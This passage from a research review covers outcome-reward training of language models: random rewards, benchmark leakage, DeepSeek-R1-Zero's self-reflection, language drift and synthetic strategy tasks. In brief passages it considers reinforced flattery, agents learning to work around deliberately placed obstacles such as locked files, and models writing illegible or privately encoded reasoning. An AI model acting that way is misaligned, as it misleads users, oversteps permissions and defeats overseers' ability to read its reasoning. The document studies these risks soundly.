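Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 training steps. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly and reached 95.6%.

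If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, that increase would have raised the score to about 59.5%, roughly half of the way to the score reached with random rewards, so the model must also have improved in other ways. Shao and colleagues found one such improvement by rewarding any answer that didn't repeat itself at length, which also raised the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores.

They then induced the habit directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding every answer that contained the word "python" made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more than 99% of the time after 20 training steps, and its score also rose.

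When an answer had to avoid Python to earn its reward, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 but smaller gains on harder tests, and the true reward still raised scores. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned model, used code in 98% of its answers and did worse with it. This restriction turned its losses into gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 points with the wrong-answer reward.

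When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on true answers, by contrast, its use of code rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as its solutions in ordinary language became more accurate.

### A low starting score and leaked problems

Some of the gain may come from a starting score that understates what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat what its starting model achieves with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues' own tests support this concern. Replacing the default prompt with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, raised the starting model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, compared with 70.8% after training with random rewards.

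Problems from the MATH-500 benchmark may also have leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They showed each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

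They then generated new arithmetic problems at random, with up to 20 steps each, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 and 10 steps. The model got too few answers exactly right to learn from, so they gave partial credit for close ones. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and scored higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding the worst answers made performance collapse.

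Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that leakage, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. They argue that clipping strengthens memorised answers because the model gives their tokens high probability.

There is good evidence for the leak, but the arithmetic test doesn't rule out the explanation based on habits. Strengthening a common habit helps only where the habit produces right answers, and writing a program that nobody runs may not help much with ten steps of decimal arithmetic. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of stored answers cannot explain. The model stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. It may have learned both some of the answers and a way of handling problems that look like these.

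Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. During training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both. Copying internal values from the trained model into the untrained one recovered many of the new correct answers. The researchers identified layers 18 to 20 as the place where the model commits to retrieving an answer, and they could raise or lower its performance on the leaked problems by scaling particular neurons there.

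The way they identified leaked problems for these internal tests weakens the conclusion. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a problem the model newly solved by switching to code would also count. On LiveMathBench, where they expected no leakage, they saw a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

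### Which findings have held up

Later work makes the original result look narrower. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model entirely on answers from its own attempts that had been verified as wrong. The model earned 149% more reward than it did on clean data, because it already tended to give those answers, but its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter. Shao and colleagues had suggested that wrong labels help because many are close to the correct answer and because an attempt can match one only if it states a readable answer. Those benefits evidently depend on the model and the data.

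*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested true and random rewards at twelve successive checkpoints from a model's pretraining. Nothing changed at the earliest checkpoint. At the other eleven, true rewards raised the score in every run, while random rewards raised it in 28 of 88 runs and lowered it in 59. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of random rewards was not statistically reliable in either direction at any single checkpoint. Random rewards can clearly change a model a great deal, but they don't usually improve it.

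The effect is not confined to Qwen. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance dropped sharply. They take this as evidence that leakage does not explain the gains, although they also say that both the base model and the teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. The model almost never used code to solve these tasks, before or after training. The study links such effects to how well the model can already do the task, as measured by pass@k.

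*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, lists clipping, leakage and model strength as competing explanations and leaves the question open. All three could be partly right, since a strong model may have both useful habits and memorised answers, and clipping or chance could strengthen either. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, though they disputed what the gains mean. The broader suggestion that almost any reward will improve mathematical reasoning has not held up.

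Training on a single problem can also raise scores, although its reward does carry information. Wang, Yang and colleagues introduced this method in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). When Shao and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on one problem with a correct answer raised the MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 for the full training set. As with the weaker rewards, the method often failed on other model families. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. One mathematics problem cannot teach a model biology, so training must have changed how the model used what it already knew.

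### What a strengthened habit implies about goals

The random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the clearest case of elicitation so far. The model learned to write Python in pretraining, and training made it do so in nearly every answer, even though the reward had nothing to do with Python. None of these studies measured aims, but a similar process might affect them. Suppose a base model tells users what they want to hear in 65% of its answers, because many people in its training data did the same. A training run that never rewards flattery could still raise that figure to 95%. An unwelcome tendency would then have survived from pretraining, which is consistent with the hopeful argument about imitation-learned goals.

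If clipping is the cause, random rewards favour tendencies that are already common and would do little to strengthen a rare one. In the earlier programming example, the real tests favoured the 4% of attempts that aimed only to pass them, but a coin flip would not have. We can therefore infer little from the random-reward results about which aims persist when the reward is informative. When Qwen was rewarded for correct answers, even its habit of writing code declined once it had a better way to earn the reward.

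## What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without worked examples

The best-known evidence that outcome-based training can do more than strengthen old habits comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to copy. During training, the model began to check its work, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. In their January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers called these behaviours spontaneous. In the later *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), they explain that they left out human examples because human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

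### Two rewards and a template

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It used GRPO with two rewards. For the accuracy reward, a rule compared mathematical answers with the correct ones, or a compiler ran programs against test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two tags, separate from its answer. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the attempts, because the model may learn to exploit such a network's mistakes during a long training run.

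DeepSeek-R1-Zero received each question in a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a user's problem and then answers. The template contained no instruction to reflect or to use any particular strategy. But the model, which had been trained to predict text, had to continue as an assistant who thinks before answering, so even this sparse set-up drew on something it had learned from text.

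Both versions give an average score of 15.6% on AIME 2024 at the start of training. The final score is 71.0% in the preprint and 77.9% in *Nature*. Both also report 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems, when only the model's most common answer to each problem is scored, out of 64 answers in the preprint and 16 in *Nature*.

A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* breaks down results on the MATH competition problems by difficulty. Accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95%. The model therefore produced many correct attempts for training to reinforce from early on, even on the hardest of these problems.

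During training, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek also counted ten words that might signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end. Longer responses could account for much of that increase, because they will contain more of these words even if the model reflects no more often per sentence. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the finished model with its base model on 500 MATH questions and found that the average correct response had grown about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters.

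The model's use of the word "wait" is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the length of its responses. The word hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent, in bursts, after step 8,000. A steady increase in length would not produce this pattern.

### The "aha moment"

Guo and colleagues connect the rise of "wait" with what they call an "aha moment", which they illustrate with a transcript from a partly trained version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and gets

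x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

A little later the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

The fourth-degree equation was correct. The published excerpt shows the model interrupting a derivation and starting again without anyone telling it to. The excerpt ends soon after the restart, while the model is repeating steps it had already done properly, so it doesn't show the model finding a mistake or reaching the answer. One transcript is not enough to establish how often this happened, whether it helped, or whether the base model did the same. The accuracy reward did not depend on the model using these particular words, and "aha moment" is an ordinary English phrase that the model must have learned in pretraining.

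### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 500 questions with DeepSeek's template to find out whether the base model already showed self-reflection. The model wrote "Aha!" before applying a trigonometric identity. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction looks like something from an online forum. Nearly all the base models in the study, which also included Qwen and Llama models, showed some self-reflection.

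Words such as "wait" often appeared without reflection, so the researchers identified reflection by combining a list of 15 more specific phrases, such as "double-check" and "think again", with the judgment of another language model. The phrases varied by model family. Llama models often wrote "think again", while "re-evaluate" was common in Qwen models and never appeared in DeepSeek's. The researchers suggest that differences in pretraining data explain this variation.

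DeepSeek's later explanation is close to elicitation. In the revised preprint, DeepSeek says that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the pretraining data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add such material deliberately. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may therefore have inherited some of its reasoning style from other language models, not directly from people.

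*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, examined when reflection appears during pretraining. It tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each prompt contained a question and a chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,". A checkpoint succeeded if it still reached the right answer. One version of the test used errors inserted by stronger models. Another used the checkpoint's own errors on questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong.

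The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and from at least one of its own errors in 154. These counts are weak evidence, because a single recovery was enough even in sets with thousands of questions, and any correct answer counted as reflection even if the model never mentioned a mistake. The trend over pretraining is stronger evidence. For planted errors, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76. Later checkpoints also acknowledged planted errors more often. With their own errors, checkpoints improved more consistently at pointing out mistakes than at correcting them.

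These studies make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning created reflection. DeepSeek observed that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, which is compatible with the studies' findings, since a behaviour can be rare in ordinary output and still appear often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Knowing how and knowing when

A model that can correct a mistake still has to decide when to look for one. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that base models can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning, and that later training mainly teaches them when to use each one.

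An experiment in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* separates the two. On a set of school word problems with planted errors, the researchers compared three prompts, which ended with no cue, with "Wait,", or with "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy with "Wait," was close to

e × B + (1 − e) × A,

where e is the fraction of responses that openly acknowledged an error, B is accuracy after the explicit admission, and A is accuracy with no cue when the model did not mention an error. In other words, once a model noticed that something was wrong, it did about as well as when the prompt had told it so.

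Suppose that a model answers correctly in 60% of the responses where it acknowledges an error and 20% of the rest. If it acknowledges an error in 30% of responses, its overall accuracy is 32%. If training raised that share to 90% and left the other two rates unchanged, accuracy would rise to 56%. The model would acknowledge errors more often without getting better at correcting them. Reinforcement learning on correct answers could produce this change without adding any new reasoning step. However, the formula behind this calculation describes checkpoints from pretraining, and nobody has shown that it accounts for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains.

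The habits a model has beforehand also affect how much it gains from training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four of them:

- verification, or checking intermediate results
- backtracking, or revising an approach after finding an error
- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the desired result

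According to Qu's summary of their findings, models that lacked these habits at the start improved less under the same reinforcement learning. The researchers then primed such models with text rich in the habits, in one case through further pretraining. The primed models, including one that had previously stopped improving, gained substantially more from reinforcement learning. This intervention shows that the habits help cause the later gains, whereas a correlation alone could have meant only that better models have both.

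The list of habits partly depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, used the same framework but replaced backward chaining with enumeration (working through all possible cases) because backward chaining was not relevant to its problems.

Liu and colleagues ran a related experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that was weak at mathematics. They applied reinforcement learning to the original model and to two versions with extra pretraining. One version was trained on additional mathematical text, and the other on the same text and then on questions with their solutions. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

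| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With extra mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With extra text, questions and solutions | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The version with the lowest starting score had the highest final score. It had presumably learned mathematics that it did not show when given DeepSeek's template. But extra pretraining adds knowledge as well as habits, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the habits the way the priming experiment tries to.

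The developers' results with a smaller model also suggest that the base model matters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B produced a weaker model than fine-tuning it on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers concluded that the patterns a larger base model discovers are crucial. If rewards alone were enough to create these patterns, the size of the base model should matter less.

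### Why the responses became so long

Researchers often take DeepSeek-R1-Zero's longer responses as a sign that it learned to reason more thoroughly. Liu and colleagues show that the GRPO formula can also make responses longer, because the usual version divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in it. In the multiplication example from earlier sections, each wrong attempt had an advantage of −0.375, which is −0.00075 per token over 500 tokens but only −0.000075 over 5,000. The update therefore discourages each token of the longer wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of the shorter one. For correct answers, the division favors shorter responses, because it encourages each of their tokens more strongly.

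They removed this division, and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, in a version they called Dr. GRPO, and compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose, but with ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. The researchers found the same division by length in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, so it may also have lengthened responses in other groups' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result.

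How much this affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself is less clear. The formula in the preprint does not divide by length, and it is unclear from the paper whether the training program did. The bias also doesn't directly explain why correct responses became eight times as long, since it favours short correct answers. Some of that growth probably comes from the trained model solving harder problems, which need more working, and some may come from longer reasoning succeeding more often, as Wen and colleagues suggest.

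Liu and colleagues selected questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Reflection may still help, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly. A fairer test would stop the model just before it reflected, continue from that point with and without the reflection, and compare the results.

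### Mixed languages and unfamiliar wording

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues attribute the switching to the base model's pretraining on several languages, mainly those two. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation, so the switching is weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model anything new.

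Training does seem to encourage mixing languages when no reward discourages it. The revised preprint describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning gradually became less consistent in its language. Adding a reward for keeping to one language prevented this. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, while coding scores fell slightly.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study a stronger departure from human writing, in which a model uses words in unusual ways or writes reasoning that people cannot follow. They define language drift as the KL divergence from the distribution of human reasoning and answers to the model's distribution, averaged over prompts. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people would write.

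They prove that outcome rewards put no upper limit on this drift. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model could write its reasoning in a private code and still get the full reward. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the model must keep giving reasonable probability to a fixed set of written examples. They say explicitly that this theorem about what rewards permit does not show that rewards cause drift.

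Another of their theorems states that loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum reward. They conclude that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and the best performance. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because its measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. As a model becomes more certain of the right answer, the probability it gives to the human error approaches zero, and the measured drift grows without limit, even if the model's reasoning stays in ordinary English.

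Their experiments used three small base models and the GSM8K word problems, which come with written solutions. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning. To measure legibility, they showed part of a model's reasoning, without the question, to three other language models and recorded how often these guessed the first model's eventual answer. In the last column of the table, a negative number means that reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

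| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The starting accuracies count a response as correct if its first or last answer was right, because the base models often answered and then invented further questions. Much of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and they were the only models whose reasoning became less legible. The pattern was nearly the same when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement-learning runs also had more trouble reading one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned models did, which suggests that each run changed the reasoning in a different way.

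Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour on tasks a model cannot solve with its existing abilities. The results are suggestive, but they come from only three models, which differ in many other ways. The tasks were not new in the strict sense either. At 8% accuracy, Llama would produce a correct answer in about three quarters of groups of 16 attempts, so its improvement still counts as elicitation. The fine-tuned models had also been trained on clearly written solutions to similar problems, which may explain part of the difference in legibility.

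Large models sometimes write reasoning that people cannot follow. Jose (2025), whose work Sullivan and Koller describe, found apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning from leading models. Removing these passages considerably reduced performance, so they seem to have been useful. If the language a model reasons in moves away from human text, it is harder to assume that the model is still imitating how a person would think, and harder to infer its aims from its reasoning. But a change in language does not by itself show a change in aims, just as an engineer may switch to private shorthand without changing the purpose of the work.

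### An inherited habit and a learned persistence

Most of the evidence suggests that DeepSeek-R1-Zero inherited the habit of checking and learned from rewards to use it much more. This gives some support to the idea that training preserves human-like reasoning, but less to the idea that it preserves the model's dispositions, because when and how often a model uses a habit is itself a disposition.

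Persistence is a clear example. Pretraining text includes mathematicians who try a fourth approach after three have failed, and others who admit they are stuck and ask a colleague. Under DeepSeek's accuracy reward, admitting defeat earns no more than a wrong answer. If trying again succeeds even once in twenty attempts, it earns more reward on average than stopping, so training favours carrying on. The reward changes how often the model shows each of these human behaviours.

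This kind of persistence is mostly welcome in mathematics. But an agent working on a company's computers may meet an obstacle that someone put there deliberately, such as a locked file or a refused permission. A reward for finishing the task would then favour looking for a way round the obstacle, unless the verifier also penalised doing so. DeepSeek's experiments measured scores, response length and wording, and did not test whether persistence learned on mathematics problems carries over to such a case.

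## Controlled tests of strategies the starting model lacked

Nobody can list every strategy in the pretraining text of a large base model such as DeepSeek-V3-Base, so a method that seems new after reinforcement learning might have been in that text. Researchers avoid much of this uncertainty with synthetic tasks. They invent a small set of rules, teach a model only part of what it needs, and test whether it can learn the rest from outcome rewards.

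### Two functions and a withheld combination

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (not the overtraining study described earlier), Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that each change a string in a fixed way. One removes adjacent duplicates, turning aab into ab. Another puts quotation marks around each character, turning ab into «a»«b». The names were meaningless, such as func_16, so a model could not guess from them what the functions did. To solve a combined problem, a model has to apply one function to the output of another, in the right order.

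In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct saw each function's definition and worked out its output for various strings. The researchers then trained the model by next-token prediction on its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. They deleted the definitions from the prompts so that the model had to remember what each function name meant. In the second stage, the model practised on combinations of two functions, using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The test problems combined functions that the second stage had left out.

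Accuracy on three-function problems rose from about 5% to 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%, although no training problem combined more than two functions. When the second stage used only single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems but stayed near zero on combinations of three or more.

The researchers also trained a copy by rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems. It reached 15% on new two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function ones, compared with 64% and 27% for the copy trained with GRPO.

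The skill carried over to Countdown, a game where players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A copy that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on one- and two-function string problems, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. Training on single string functions raised the score only to about 20%. A model that could combine string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

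On five-function problems, the trained model led its starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as it did on the benchmarks Yue and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning was unlikely to teach anything new on those benchmarks, because the base models could already solve most of the problems.

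The three-function result is weaker evidence of creation than it looks. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of containing a success, so this gain counts as elicitation. The growing lead on longer combinations is better evidence, but Llama's pretraining data presumably included many nested function calls, and the first stage then fine-tuned it on single functions only. Before GRPO, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination. After GRPO it no longer did this, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. GRPO may therefore have restored an ability to handle nested calls that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

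### A grammar with known pretraining

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this doubt by pretraining a small network from scratch on an artificial grammar. The grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one, two or three longer strings. If b can expand into dff, then dff can contract to b. The pretraining text consisted entirely of chains of these steps, each applying one rule.

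In the reinforcement-learning task, the network received a long string and had to contract it to a single target letter. The reward was 1 if the network wrote its steps in the required format and ended on the target, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the steps in between followed the rules.

The harder problems needed more single-rule steps than would fit within the 256-token limit, so the network had to find shorter solutions. Two kinds of step that did not appear in pretraining can shorten a solution. What the researchers call a macro contraction combines two successive steps into one. For example, if the rules contract ae to c and bc to a, a macro contraction rewrites bae directly as a. A parallel contraction applies two separate rules at once, for example by rewriting dffae as bc.

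The pretrained network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Its early successes used mostly single rules. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. By the end, most of the macros it used had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing shortcuts it had learned.

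These complete solutions meet the definition of creation, since the pretrained network produced none of them in 32,768 attempts. They are also compositions, because every macro is built from rules the network had learned. The token limit explains part of the original failure. With a higher limit, the pretrained network might have reached some targets by applying one rule at a time, although it solved only 10 of the 16 problems that did fit within the original limit.

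Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, most of which broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to the way GRPO uses failures. In a group with n successes among G attempts, suppose a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain it gives a total proportional to

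k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n),

which is the share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a rule-breaking step appears in one success and nine failures, the result is 0.25 − 0.75. GRPO therefore makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and imitates the whole successful attempt, including the bad step.

Valid steps thus became dominant without a direct reward for validity, but this result depends on whether invalid steps can also earn the reward. According to the main text, the network sees only the string to be contracted, in which case an invalid step would usually lead to the wrong letter. According to an appendix, it also sees the target. If so, it could have earned the reward by writing the target down, and its preference for valid steps would be much more surprising. The same formula would also favour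 a trick for passing tests if the trick were more common among successes than among failures.

Whether the network developed macros also depended on how the pretraining text arranged the basic rules. When contractions rarely followed one another in that text, the network never reliably developed macros, and adding more contractions without placing them in longer runs did not help. Rewards could teach the network to compress sequences of contractions only if the pretraining text had included long runs of them.

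The researchers trained an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved harder ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in four increasingly hard groups of 40, with 16 attempts per problem. All of these solutions used a valid macro.

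Qwen3-4B also learned to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, although the fine-tuning examples never showed this step and the GRPO problems never required it. The step may still have come from pretraining, because it relies on a standard identity in logic, that "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. The small network gives cleaner evidence of a new strategy, and the Qwen experiment makes it more plausible that larger models can form such strategies too.

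### Help for problems with no initial success

GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, so researchers who report progress on such problems have usually added something to the basic method.

ProRL trained for longer and on many kinds of problems, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Its developers report that on some tasks the starting model failed every sampled attempt, while the trained model always succeeded. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that, overall, more problems became unsolved than newly solved after ProRL training. But ProRL combined so many kinds of training problems that it is hard to tell where a new strategy came from.

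*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of tests that separates problems by kind. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with a new programming language, which no model could have seen in pretraining, and explained the language in the prompt. In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

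Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in this family, with 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. With partial credit for each test passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped improving, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test.

The researchers then used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts passed every test. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved nearly all the test problems.

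With 768 attempts per step, even a success rate of 0.01% would give about 35 successes in 450 steps, so very rare successes can matter. The warm-up probably helped by raising the success rate from practically zero to one high enough for training to continue with the all-or-nothing reward. Nobody showed the model a solution, so it must have found its strategy through its own attempts and the test results.

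On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, however, partial credit left the full-pass rate at zero. Practice on related problems that required recognising patterns in the tape could replace the warm-up and prepare the model for the target family, but practice on about equally difficult problems that required reading the tape as a number could not.

In another part of DELTA, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Sun and colleagues trained it separately on features such as gravity and moving containers, with an all-or-nothing reward. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of these features, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost no problems that needed a different idea, such as recognising that a ball will repeat the same path forever.

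In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They then picked 10 problems the model rarely solved and 10 that were slightly too hard for it. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then trained it with GRPO on a larger set. They repeated this cycle three times.

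Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed to solve it. Their trained versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

Some of the starting scores look too low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH-500. A tight token limit or a formatting problem could explain this, in which case part of the gain might come from learning to finish an answer properly. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on the teacher's solutions without subsequent reinforcement learning. If the starting model learned a new method from those solutions, then the method came from imitation, as Li and Liu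 argue it can, and reinforcement learning made the model use it reliably.

### Measuring what training has to supply

Besides sampling, researchers can look for missing abilities by measuring how much a model has to change, or how much information it has to absorb, before it performs well. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of that improvement.

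These results concern fine-tuning in general, so they do not isolate the effect of outcome rewards. But they fit the earlier experiment with 13 trained numbers, which also suggested that the model already had most of the ability.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a model learns from its training examples. The measure adds up the bits needed to encode each training answer as the model learns, then subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same answers. Suppose two models begin by guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions, so that each answer takes one bit to encode. One model becomes perfect after 10 examples and the other after 500. Training has supplied about 10 bits to the first and 500 to the second, although both went from 50% to 100% accuracy. This suggests that the first model already had the ability,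 while training had to teach it to the second.

Such a measure could complement pass@k on tasks like Manufactoria, where the starting model never succeeds in a practical number of attempts. If the model needed very little information to start succeeding, it probably already had a usable strategy.

### Whole solutions and component skills

Many of these findings fit Qu's distinction between having whole solutions and having only the component skills. Most of Yue and colleagues' benchmark problems belong to what Qu calls the amplification regime, where the starting model already produces whole solutions. The longer string combinations were composition-limited, because the model had the skills but rarely combined them. A problem is acquisition-limited if the model lacks a component skill.

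One proposed test is to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it completes the rest. A large improvement over starting from scratch suggests that its main difficulty is assembling the solution.

Qu tested the scheme on three small models, using two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Different versions of each model received different supervised training, then the same GRPO training. A rollout earned the reward only if every intermediate step was correct. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded before and after GRPO.

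| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
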